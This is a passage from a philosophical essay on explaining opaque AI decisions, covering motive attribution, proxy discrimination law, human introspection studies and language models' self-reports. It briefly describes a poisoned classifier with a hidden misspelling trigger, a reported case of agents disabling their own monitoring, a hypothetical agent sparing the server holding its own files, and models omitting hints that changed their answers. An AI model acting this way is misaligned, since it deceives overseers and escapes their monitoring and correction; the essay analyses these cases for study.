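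A prisoner with a high score might want to know whether he would have scored lower if he were of a different race but had the same record. The explanation implies that he would, but the network would give him the same score. Accurate predictions for past prisoners don't reveal the mistake, because race and criminal history usually vary together in their files. An auditor could discover it by changing one and keeping the other fixed, as Pomerleau did with his pictures of roads.

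Zerilli could accept this test, since he already wants explanations to predict the system's outputs for new inputs. But the more of these altered cases an explanation has to predict, the less it can differ from what the network actually computes. Zerilli began by arguing that a good explanation needn't be faithful to the system, but an explanation that has to answer the prisoner's question correctly must be faithful at least about race.

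## When is it right to attribute a motive to a machine?

Even after an auditor tells the prisoner that his race made no difference to his score, he may suspect that the network is out to get people like him. That would be a motive, a standing concern like Othello's jealousy. Facts about what a machine is for or what its builders trained it to do are not enough to justify attributing a motive to it, though people who do so often rely on them.

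### From thermostats to agents

A thing's *function* is what people make it or use it to do. The function of a parole classifier is to help a parole board judge who will reoffend. Its *training objective* is the quantity that the training procedure is designed to reduce or increase, such as the gap between the network's scores and the labels. The objective can differ from the function. For example, if the labels record new arrests, training fits the network to arrests, although the board wants to know about crimes. A *goal* here means a state that a system steers towards despite disturbance.

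A thermostat has a goal in the sense that if someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer and the room returns to 22 degrees. A chess program has one too, because it searches for another way to win when its opponent blocks an attack. Zerilli concedes that a parole tool has no goal of this kind, since it only reproduces the responses it learned in training. If a clerk mistypes a prisoner's age and the score jumps from low to high, nothing in the network brings it back down.

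In a footnote, Zerilli suggests that a classifier might still want something in nearly the thermostat's sense. If one input strongly indicates a category and another input fails to override it, we could say that the network wants to assign that category. But this only means that one weight is larger than another, as when A's 115 adverse signals overrode her 85 favourable ones, or when the heavier side of a pair of kitchen scales goes down.

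| | Function | Training objective | Goal despite disturbance | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Keep a room comfortable | None | The set temperature | None |
| Parole classifier | Inform a parole board | Match the labels in past records | None | None |
| Chess program | Give people a game | None if programmers wrote its rules; often winning if they trained it | Winning | At most winning |
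| AI agent | Do tasks for its user | Predict text, then succeed at tasks | Finishing the task | Disputed |

A chess program can have a goal without having a motive. Its goal of winning functions partly like a motive, because it makes an exposed king relevant to the choice of move, but it affects only play on the board. A human player might want to win to impress her father, and that concern would also affect which tournaments she enters and whether she plays when he is away. The program has no comparable concern behind its moves.

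It is harder to decide whether to attribute motives to an *AI agent*, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent can try a second tool when the first one fails, and some agents keep notes from one session to the next. An agent also does many different tasks, so a concern that was not part of any of them could show up in all of them.

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on each of five traits and averaging the scores. The traits are purpose, foresight, volition (starting things unprompted), commitment over time and coherence. They imagine an agent that drafts contracts for a lawyer and revises clauses on its own initiative. It might score about 3.0, which they think could justify requiring the lawyer to approve key clauses. Developers could lower an agent's score by giving it less memory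 or letting it plan fewer steps ahead.

Nobody has validated this test yet, and the average can mislead. An agent with full marks for everything except volition, where it got 0, would score 3.2 and outrank the drafting agent despite never starting anything unprompted. The score also measures how organised a system's pursuit of a goal is, not why it pursues that goal, so a spy and a loyal employee could both get full marks.

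### Are a machine's aims only its designer's?

Some philosophers would say that no machine could have a motive of its own. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) examines the idea that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even if its behaviour sometimes surprises the designer. He discusses an argument from a 1981 paper by Lynne Rudder Baker, who held that agents must be able to form intentions, which means thinking, with endorsement, "I shall do this". This requires a first-person perspective, which no amount of third-person information can supply. Oedipus, for example, can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. Baker concluded that computers cannot act because they only process information by rules.

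Berkich replies that this is too demanding even for people. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger climbs the nearest tree, and would lose time if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree". Berkich turns instead to Donald Davidson's account, on which someone acts with an intention if a favourable attitude towards some result, and a belief that the action will bring it about, cause the action in the right way. The last condition rules out cases where someone gets the intended result only by accident. For example, a man who wants to go to England might board a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario, and reach England because a hijacker diverts it there.

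Baker later allowed for a simpler first-person perspective in animals. A dog that wants its bone digs where it buried the bone, without needing any concept of itself.

Davidson's account can allow for machine intentions, but only if the machine has something that amounts to a favourable attitude. It matters little that someone else gave the machine its aims, since children's concerns can be their own even when their parents instilled them. A parole classifier has no motive for a simpler reason, because it doesn't steer towards any outcome.

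### What people say about a self-driving car

Most people talk about the purposes of machines without worrying about whether they are right to. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, measured how readily people do this. The researchers made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each featuring a blue car. In one, the car slows down before a corner because a building blocks the view, then stops for pedestrians.

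In the first study, 54 people each watched seven of the animations and learned where the blue car was heading. The researchers told half of them that it was a self-driving car and described it to the rest simply as a car. Participants then described in their own words what the car did, explained why it took those actions rather than others to reach its goal, explained how the scene had influenced it, and suggested changes to the scene that would have made it act differently.

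Purposes often appeared even in the plain descriptions. Of 361 descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to". This figure is rough because the list of phrases included "have to" and "need to", which don't always express a purpose, and participants already knew the car's destination.

In the second study, 382 other people rated the remaining 986 answers for how satisfying, complete and detailed they were. Each person rated 13 answers about one animation. Answers to the questions about purposes and influences were rated slightly higher than suggested changes to the scene, with coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10 in the researchers' statistical model, and purposes did no better than influences by this comparison. But whichever question an answer responded to, people rated it higher if they thought it mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions. This predicted the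 ratings better than any other feature the researchers measured. Earlier experiments had found that people preferred counterfactual explanations, but they used very simple algorithms, such as one that judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit.

Explanations of the self-driving car and the ordinary car did not differ detectably in their ratings or in how much they seemed to mention purposes. This is not a fully direct comparison of humans and machines, because only the people who wrote the explanations were told different things about the car, and the rating questions always called it self-driving.

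These results show how people talk, but they are not evidence that the blue car had purposes. The car was animated, and the researchers laid out its movements in software, so no driver or driving program was waiting for the pedestrians. Participants may have been describing an imaginary car, much as readers discuss Hamlet's motives, but they still talked readily about its purposes.

The remark "it's waiting for them to cross" has a strength of 0 on Nair's measure of evidence if people are equally likely to make it whether or not the car has that purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues compare such talk to complaining that a car "doesn't want to start today", and concede that people may only be reasoning as if machines had mental states.

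Attributing motives is useful because a purpose predicts behaviour across many changes in circumstances. Someone who intends to drive home, for example, will take another road if her usual one is closed. This suggests a better test for attributing a motive to a machine than how people talk about it. An engineer can close a self-driving car's usual road and see whether it takes another route to the same destination.

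### A classifier that never sees race

Claims about motive matter most when a classifier disadvantages a group. It can do this without data on who belongs to the group by using a *stand-in variable*, an input that correlates with membership.

Suppose a bank's loan officers used to refuse 30% of applicants from one group but 10% of other applicants with similar finances. The group makes up 80% of applicants in the north of the city and 20% in the south, so the officers refused 26% of northerners and 14% of southerners. The bank deletes group membership from its records and trains a classifier to predict the officers' decisions. Postcode still helps to predict them, so training gives it a weight. If postcode were the only input, a northern postcode would add about 0.77 to the log-odds of refusal compared with a southern one. The officers were prejudiced, but the training procedure only reduced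 prediction errors, and the bank's current staff need not share the prejudice.

An auditor who knows which group each past applicant belonged to can find out why postcode predicts refusals. Within each group, the officers refused northerners and southerners equally often, so postcode predicts refusals only as a stand-in for group. If the officers had also refused northerners more often because a factory there had closed, postcode would still predict refusals within each group, and the auditor would have to separate the two effects.

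Deleting the postcode may not solve the problem either. If an applicant is initially as likely as not to belong to the group, 30 independent entries in her file that each add 0.1 to the log-odds of membership together raise its probability to about 95%, though each entry alone is almost useless as a stand-in. Many small contributions can therefore leave an auditor with no particular stand-in to remove, just as they left A without a decisive reason.

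### Why intent tests fit badly

American law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court required evidence of discriminatory intent, not just discriminatory effects, for discrimination claims under the Constitution. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) imagines a judge who usually follows the sentences recommended by an opaque system. The system learned from past sentences that reflect racial bias, and the defendant's zip code, which correlates with race, has become decisive. The defendant can show that the recommendations fall more heavily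 on one race. But the judge had no discriminatory intent and, on Bathaee's view, neither did the system.

Bathaee distinguishes *strong* black boxes, whose inputs nobody can rank by importance, from *weak* ones, whose inputs experts can roughly rank. Even with a weak black box, a high rank for zip code would not prove an intention to discriminate. It might not even show that zip code mattered in a particular defendant's case, since an input can be decisive for one person and irrelevant for another.

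The same difficulty arises in monopoly law, where a case often depends on whether a company had a legitimate business reason for what it did. In another of Bathaee's examples, a software company uses AI to remove features that perform badly, and the AI removes one that a competitor relies on. The feature may have slowed the software down, removing it may have been profitable because it hurt the competitor, or the managers may have deployed the AI expecting this result. Bathaee thinks nobody could tell which by examining the AI afterwards.

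This is too pessimistic about what an audit can find. Someone with access to the sentencing system could change only the zip code and run it again, and could test the other program on features that no competitor uses. But Bathaee is right that such tests don't reveal intent. Although opacity makes it harder to find out what an output depended on, that dependence isn't a motive even in a fully transparent system. Anyone can read a one-line rule that adds ten months to the sentence for certain zip codes, but the rule doesn't show whether its author was thinking about race. For that, a court needs evidence about people, such as their emails and testimony.

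Bathaee proposes a sliding scale, under which existing tests of intent would still largely apply when AI only assists a human decision. When a system acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it is, what limits its creators or users set, and how carefully they monitored it. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, would rely on objective standards like those many areas of law already use. They warn that people who use AI programs may escape liability if it depends on intention, because the programs don't have intentions in the way humans do.

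In 2026, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule removing the "effects test" from the federal regulation on equal access to credit, effective 21 July. Since 1977, the regulation had said that Congress intended this test, which allowed claims of disparate impact. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), lenders remain liable for disparate treatment, including the use of neutral criteria as proxies for a protected characteristic. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority.

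Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the courts will accept the Bureau's reading. The rule doesn't change state laws or the Fair Housing Act, which covers many mortgages. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore predicts the largest effects in areas such as credit cards, personal loans and car loans.

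*DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in June the Justice Department accused the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, of violating civil rights law with its guidelines. In a legal opinion, which is not a court ruling, the department concluded that disparate-impact liability covers only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (Knappenberger, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, 2026).

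Under rules like these, a lot depends on what it means to use something as a proxy. A manager who chooses postcode as an input to keep a group out is clearly using it as a proxy. In the invented bank, training gave postcode its weight because it tracked the group, but nobody intended that. The postcode functioned as a proxy just as the switch in the gas explosion functioned as a detonator. If "use" implies a purpose, the bank may not be liable, even though the auditor can prove that the postcode only stood in for the group.

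### Whose motive is it?

When a classifier disadvantages a group, the people who built it or deploy it may have a motive for doing so. A builder might choose particular inputs or labels because of whom they exclude. A bank might buy a classifier for the same reason, or might buy it innocently, learn about the effect from an audit and keep using it. The bank can know about the effect without wanting it. But if it could switch at no cost to an equally accurate classifier without the effect, and refuses, its claim that it doesn't want the effect becomes harder to believe.

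It is also possible that nobody involved has such a motive, particularly when one company builds the software and others use it. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him on those grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

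That decision allows the claims to proceed but does not establish that anyone discriminated. If Mobley's account is right, employers who never saw his application can hardly have rejected him out of personal hostility, and Workday's engineers had probably never heard of him. A court doesn't have to find a motive in the software before asking whether the companies should have tested it and who should pay for the harm.

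### Can a machine have an ulterior motive?

In 2020, Zerilli wrote that supervised learning systems "are not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". This is right about ordinary classifiers. The parole network takes in one file and produces one score. It stores nothing about earlier prisoners and receives no information about what happens to them afterwards, so it could not favour one of them for a later benefit. Training also rewarded it only for matching the labels.

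A classifier can still serve someone else's ulterior motive. A corrupt engineer could add a few hundred false records to the training data so that the network gives a low risk score to anyone whose file contains a certain misspelling. If the files of the engineer's friends contained that misspelling, the network's general beliefs about reoffending would not predict their scores. So Zerilli's assumption that a classifier's score will follow from its beliefs depends on the honesty of the people who trained the classifier, as well as on its simplicity.

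Zerilli's claim also concerns a kind of system, not a kind of task. A parole board could now ask a large language model to sort prisoners into high and low risks. The model would be doing a classifier's job, but it would have learned from a huge variety of text and perhaps from further training on many other tasks. We can't infer anything about what such a model can do from the simplicity of a network with 54 hidden units.

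The claim is even less useful for AI agents, which can plan, take many actions in sequence and report what they have done. An agent can pursue one aim while reporting another, whether or not any existing agent has a standing motive to do this. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" for some of its agents' misbehaviour. Here too, the lack of an explanation neither establishes a motive nor rules one out.

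Changing the agent's situation would give better evidence of a motive. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its computing costs, and the agent shuts down every idle server except one, which stores the agent's own files and carries a label telling staff not to switch it off. The agent may be trying to preserve itself, or it may be following the label. Engineers can move the files to one server and the label to another, then run the task again. If the agent now spares the server with the label, it was probably following what it took to be an instruction. If it spares the one with its files, and also protects its files in quite different tasks even when this makes it fail them, a motive becomes a much better explanation.

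Even then, the engineers would have to consider whether the agent had recognised the test and changed its behaviour because of it. The parole network gives the same score to the same file whether or not anyone is testing it.

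## Must a system be able to answer for its reasons?

When we suspect that a person acted from an ulterior motive, we usually begin by asking her why she did it. Her answer may be false, but we can question it, compare it with what she does next, and blame her if the two don't match. The parole network can't give an answer. Some philosophers would conclude that it has no reasons, because they think a being has reasons only if it can answer for them. Others think people's own answers are worth much less than we suppose.

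### Are people any better?

Before his argument about beliefs and goals, Zerilli defended a simpler one with several co-authors in 2019. They were responding to proposals like one from a House of Lords committee, which said in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could produce a full explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep networks.

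Zerilli and his co-authors reply that no human official meets this standard. A loan officer may decide in the first few seconds because an applicant is well dressed. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of which witnesses were credible, so they leave much of the judge's reasoning unreviewed. People are also good at inventing reasons afterwards. It is a double standard to accept a few sentences of explanation from people but demand to see the inner workings of a machine.

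One objection is that a machine, unlike an official, doesn't risk dismissal or disgrace when it makes a mistake. Zerilli and his co-authors answer that people need such threats only because their motives can lead them astray. They concede that a stricter standard would probably be fair for machines far more accurate and less biased than people.

This *parity argument* depends on how badly people explain themselves. Much of the evidence goes back to Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had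 mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various things. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of intended answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box.

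Nisbett and Wilson thought that such explanations come from commonly held theories about what usually influences people. They tested this with a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, which 152 students read with or without two descriptive passages. Leaving the passages out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. But 86% of the students who had read a description of a baby's messy crib said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports about themselves were no more accurate than an outsider's guess.

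These studies don't show how often people are wrong about what influenced them, since Nisbett and Wilson say they chose the situations largely because they expected people to be wrong. They also thought that people will be right when the influence is noticeable and a plausible cause, as a string of missed payments would be for a loan officer.

The stockings study may not even show that people were wrong about their reasons. According to *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might have chosen the last pair because it felt smoothest to her, without knowing that it felt smoothest because she had touched it last. Its position would then be an explanatory reason for her choice but not a motivating one, since she never considered it. If she didn't mention it when giving her reasons, she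 would not be mistaken about what she acted on.

This defence works less well for another of the 1977 studies. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms more, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They insisted that these features had made them dislike him, when their dislike of him had made the features seem irritating. They were therefore mistaken about how the considerations they cited had influenced them, as well as ignorant of a distant cause.

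### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. Johansson and Hall had already tried a new method. In their first experiment, people looked at photographs of two women, chose the more attractive face, and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen.

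*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people failed to notice 87% of the swaps when they happened, and that 70% still went undetected after the experiment. Some people explained their choice by citing features found only on the face they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the researchers also compared the wording of reasons for real and swapped choices, and found no significant difference in how certain, specific or emotional they were. By these measures, at least, a listener could not have told which explanations were for choices the speaker had really made.

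People may have noticed more than they admitted. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people in all, and swapped the picture in eight of 30 rounds. They recorded what participants said and also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person mentioned anything, and people admitted afterwards to having noticed swaps they had let pass. Someone who suspects a computer error, or doesn't want to embarrass the experimenter, may play along.

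Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of this conclusive, which seems too strong. People's pupils can respond to things they aren't aware of, and some of the comparisons involved very few people. In the first experiment, only 11 participants had usable data for swaps they never mentioned. Even if Grassi and colleagues are right, their finding only partly strengthens the case for human explanations. It would mean that people are less ignorant of their own choices than they seemed, but also that some of them knowingly gave reasons for choices they had not made.

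A more direct test would compare the reasons people give with the weights behind their choices, much as an engineer would check an explanation of the credit model. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, did this for choices between rental homes and between films. Each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed in nine features, such as a home's size, kitchen and traffic noise, and then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers calculated the weights that best fitted each person's choices and compared them with that person's report.

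The two sets of weights agreed well. The researchers calculated the correlation between them for each person, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many people in the studies of homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of only 0.44 for homes.

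To test whether people had merely inferred their weights from remembered choices, as an onlooker could, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. The observers did worse, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though the original participants had not been paid for accuracy. This suggests that people have some inside knowledge of what influences their choices. The participants knew less about how they had combined the weights. Only 35% to 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

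So people can sometimes report contributory reasons, and roughly how much each one counted. The conditions were easy, though, because the participants had nine clearly labelled features and were told in advance to watch how they chose. Nobody has shown that a loan officer could report how much each of applicant A's 200 signals counted, or how much the cut of an applicant's jacket did. The parity argument is right about hunches and first impressions, but wrong if it implies that human deciders are always as opaque as deep networks.

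### Living up to a stated reason

Peters makes a different reply in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. Suppose a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of relevant experience. If she treats inexperience as unimportant the next day, her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent, rather than conclude that it is sometimes a reason for her and sometimes not. She has learned to expect this, so once she has stated a reason she tends to act on it. Whether or not her explanation describes what moved her the first time, it commits her to a way of deciding in future. Philosophers call this effect *mindshaping*.

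Peters supports this with later experiments on choice blindness. When people saw the same two faces again, they tended to choose the one they had defended, not the one they had first picked. In an experiment on political opinions, researchers misled people about which side of an issue they had supported. Many accepted the false answer and argued for it. The change in their opinions lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

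These results show that people stick to a choice they have defended, but Peters needs evidence that they stick to the reasons they gave. Someone who says she chose a face for its earrings might choose the same face again for another reason. To find out whether she has kept to her reason, researchers would have to show her new faces with and without earrings. Peters also infers that people usually live up to their reasons, because they seldom accuse one another of failing to. But an applicant sees only one of a recruiter's decisions, so most inconsistencies would go unnoticed.

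Mindshaping also comes too late for the first person affected. If Herbert rejects April because she is a Black woman and tells her the problem was a gap in her employment, he may then be strict about such gaps for the rest of his career. That would make him more predictable, but his explanation to April would still be false. Peters accepts that people can't change the causes of past decisions, and claims only that human explanations are sometimes more transparent than a machine's.

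The explanations that the usual methods produce have no effect on the classifier. In one of Peters's examples, age and ethnicity are correlated in a set of criminal records, and an explanation program reports that a classifier rated someone a high risk because of his age, when it actually used his ethnicity. Whatever the program reports, the classifier will keep using ethnicity until a programmer finds the error. Peters thinks that people may trust such explanations too much, because they are used to hearing reasons from people who feel bound by them.

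Peters attributes an institutional version of this reply to Maclure. Courts and public bodies surround individual deciders with rules, colleagues and appeals that can correct for their poor self-knowledge. Zerilli and his co-authors had anticipated a similar reply, and pointed out that groups don't always check the quality of a reason. They cited an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if he said he had to make copies.

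### Could engineers build this into a classifier?

Peters doubts that it would be worth making a classifier's explanations determine its outputs. Banks use opaque classifiers because complicated rules can be more accurate than simple ones. If a short explanation determined the outputs, a bank could drop the classifier and apply the explanation instead.

But a stated reason rarely dictates an outcome. The recruiter can hire someone else who has no experience but a brilliant portfolio without contradicting herself, because she has committed only to counting inexperience against people. A bank could likewise require its network never to count a late payment in an applicant's favour, and leave everything else to training. The Catalan prison models met a condition of this kind, since none of them could raise an inmate's estimated risk in response to progress in rehabilitation.

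Consistency isn't enough for living up to a reason, however, because for Peters, stating the reason has to affect what happens next. If the bank tells A that each late payment added 0.1 to her score, the credit model will also add 0.1 per late payment for every later applicant, more reliably than any recruiter could. But it would have done so even if the bank had never written to her.

Engineers could arrange that as well. Suppose the bank's software stores every reason it sends to an applicant. Before issuing a new decision, it changes one entry at a time to test whether the network still counts those reasons in the same direction. If the network doesn't, the software holds back the decision and adds the conflicting cases to the next round of training. The reasons the bank has given would then shape later decisions, even though nobody can follow the network's calculations.

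A sceptic will say that this only adds a feedback loop, and that the bank made the commitment when it installed the software. Whether a system could make its own commitment depends on what a commitment is.

### Giving and asking for reasons

The American philosopher Robert Brandom has developed the most detailed answer. He starts from Wilfrid Sellars's idea that when we call someone's state knowledge, we are placing her in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and not describing what is going on inside her. Brandom calls the activity of justification a game of giving and asking for reasons.

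Suppose Alice tells Bob that it will rain this afternoon. On Brandom's account, she has committed herself to that claim and owes Bob a justification if he asks for one. She could answer that she saw rain clouds on a satellite picture. She has also entitled him to rely on what she said. If he tells Carol that they should cancel the barbecue and Carol asks why, he can refer her to Alice. All three keep track of what each is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*.

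The game also determines what people mean. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, illustrate this with some of Brandom's examples. Anyone who says that an object is made entirely of copper ought to agree that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. Someone who saw no such connections wouldn't understand the word "copper". A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire doesn't really mean it, because he has no idea that he should now run. A parrot might squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red, but Brandom compares it to a measuring instrument that labels things without describing them.

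In 2021 Bert Heinrichs and Sebastian Knell used this theory to ask whether artificial agents had entered the space of reasons. At first sight they have, because we use their outputs as premises, just as Bob used what Alice told him. When an online bookshop's software recommends a novel, we give the recommendation as our reason for buying the book. When another program flags nothing of concern in a photograph of a mole, we stop worrying.

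A customer can ask a human bookseller why she recommended a novel and come back later to argue about it, but recommendation software takes on no obligation to justify its recommendations. Heinrichs and Knell conclude that such programs are very sophisticated tools that make no claims, though they leave open whether later systems might be different. Nobody thinks that a thermometer makes claims about the weather, but we are tempted to see these programs as more than tools because they find patterns we can't.

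Heinrichs and Knell also see a difficulty for anyone who uses such a tool. If a program finds signs of a disease that a doctor has missed, its output doesn't entitle her to a diagnosis. She has to treat it as evidence, like a temperature reading, and answer for the conclusion herself. They think she can't do so if the tool is totally opaque, because she would have no reasons to give her patient.

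Marchettoni (2025) argues in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* that a system built on an extremely complex deep network can still be a rational agent. On this view, rational agency depends on being able to play what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons.

Marchettoni is right about complexity, since the human brain is enormously complex and people still justify themselves. But this does not address Heinrichs and Knell's main objection, which is that current systems, whether simple or complex, fail to undertake commitments. The disagreement is over what would count as playing the game of giving and asking for reasons. Brandom has said that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, is quite an appropriate test. Heinrichs and Knell doubt this, since much conversation is small talk that nobody expects anyone to justify.

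One can also accept Brandom's account of claims and still think that a being can have reasons without making claims. Heinrichs and Knell mention a dog that barks at a stranger before anyone else in the house has noticed him. We take the barking as a reason to lock the door, but we don't hold the dog to account for a false alarm. It seems natural to say that the dog's reason for barking was that it heard a stranger. Brandom would reply that the dog only responds reliably to strangers, as the parrot does to red things. If he is right, a classifier must be able to answer for its reasons in order to have any. If the dog does have a reason, a classifier doesn't need that ability to have reasons, although people may still want an answer from whatever decides about their loans.

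### Who vouches for the machine?

Sparrow and Flenady draw a stronger conclusion from Brandom. Asserting something is an act, and speakers are responsible for what they assert. Most philosophers agree that machines can't be morally responsible for anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines can't assert or testify, and that their outputs give nobody a reason to believe anything until a person vouches for them. They call this the *testimony gap*, by analogy with the responsibility gap that worried Baum and colleagues.

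They think nobody can hold a machine responsible, because it lacks a face and body in which we could recognise remorse. If someone claimed that a filing cabinet felt remorse, we would not know how to check. They add that their argument works equally well for readers who deny machines responsibility on other grounds.

An output seems to have some value as evidence even if no one vouches for it. Even Sparrow and Flenady accept that we can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. We could infer a high risk of default from SmartCredit's score in the same way. But the score can't shift responsibility. Bob can blame Alice if he cancels the barbecue on her word and the sun shines, whereas a loan officer who wrongly relies on SmartCredit can't blame the system.

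They also argue that a machine can't fully grasp a concept if it can't act on it. ChatGPT could work out that a red thing isn't green, but it couldn't stop at a red light. This point is weak because self-driving cars stop at red lights and language models can now control other software, so the argument would have to rest on responsibility alone.

Sparrow and Flenady are more permissive than Heinrichs and Knell about opaque tools. They think a person may vouch for a machine without knowing how it works, if she has watched it perform well over time and her peers trust her judgement. She remains answerable if it turns out to be wrong. A track record seems enough for her to vouch that SmartCredit's scores are accurate, but it doesn't let her tell Lucie what counted against Lucie. Vouching for an output is therefore different from being able to give the reasons for it.

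### Models that state their own reasons

A language model can sort a prisoner's file into high or low risk and then write out its reasons. One network then produces both the verdict and the explanation, which removes the separation that Peters relied on. The explanation can also affect what the model writes later in the same conversation, because it becomes part of the model's input.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that this amounts to having reasons. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet argues that picking at random isn't choosing, and that a model doesn't own its outputs as commitments or recognise reasons as reasons, even if it writes out several lines of argument before answering. He is right about randomness, but that does little to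 settle whether a model has reasons, because engineers can make it always pick the most probable token. Its answers would then be more repeatable but no more its own. Keshet's other claims are philosophical, and he offers no measurements to support them.

Researchers have tested the narrower question of whether a model's stated reasons match what changed its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a design much like Nisbett and Wilson's. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The models usually gave other reasons, like the students who said they liked the Tide box.

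The results were better when the reasons were weights. Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues, also in 2025, trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between things like flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated weights. Nobody told the models the weights, but they could report them fairly accurately when asked. General knowledge of what people like would not have helped, because the weights were random. Further training made the reports more accurate, even for some choices the training had not covered. Engineers can therefore train a model to explain itself better, at least for choices of this kind.

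Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can report their internal states. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word a mistake. But when Lindsey had also added the matching concept to its earlier activity, the model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it, much like the people who defended the wrong photograph.

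All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The experiments also don't settle whether a stated reason constrains a model's later outputs. Explaining a verdict doesn't change a model's weights, so if a parole board opens a new conversation for each prisoner, the reason the model gave in the first case has no effect on the second. Within a single conversation, the model may stay consistent with its earlier statements, but it may also drop a reason as soon as someone objects, whether or not the objection is sound.

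A parole board could test whether a model can answer for its reasons. Suppose the model rates a prisoner a high risk and cites two recent fights. The board can tell it that the record of the fights was a clerical error and see whether the rating falls. It can then make a weak objection, for example that the fights took place on a Tuesday, and see whether the rating stays the same. It can also give the model the files of other prisoners, with and without fights, and check whether fighting still counts against them. A model that passed only the first test might change its rating in response to any objection.

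To make reasons carry over from one prisoner to the next, the board would have to keep a record of them and supply it to the model each time. Brandom's favourite example of such a practice is the common law, in which a judge has to follow earlier decisions or justify departing from them, and later judges can overrule her if her justification is poor. The board could test whether the record made the model follow its earlier reasons by running the same files with and without it. If the model followed them only when it had the record, those reasons would be regulating its outputs in something like Peters's sense. But the model would depend on the board to keep the record and notice any departures from it, so the board would still have to answer to the prisoner.

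## What should a person refused by an opaque system be told?

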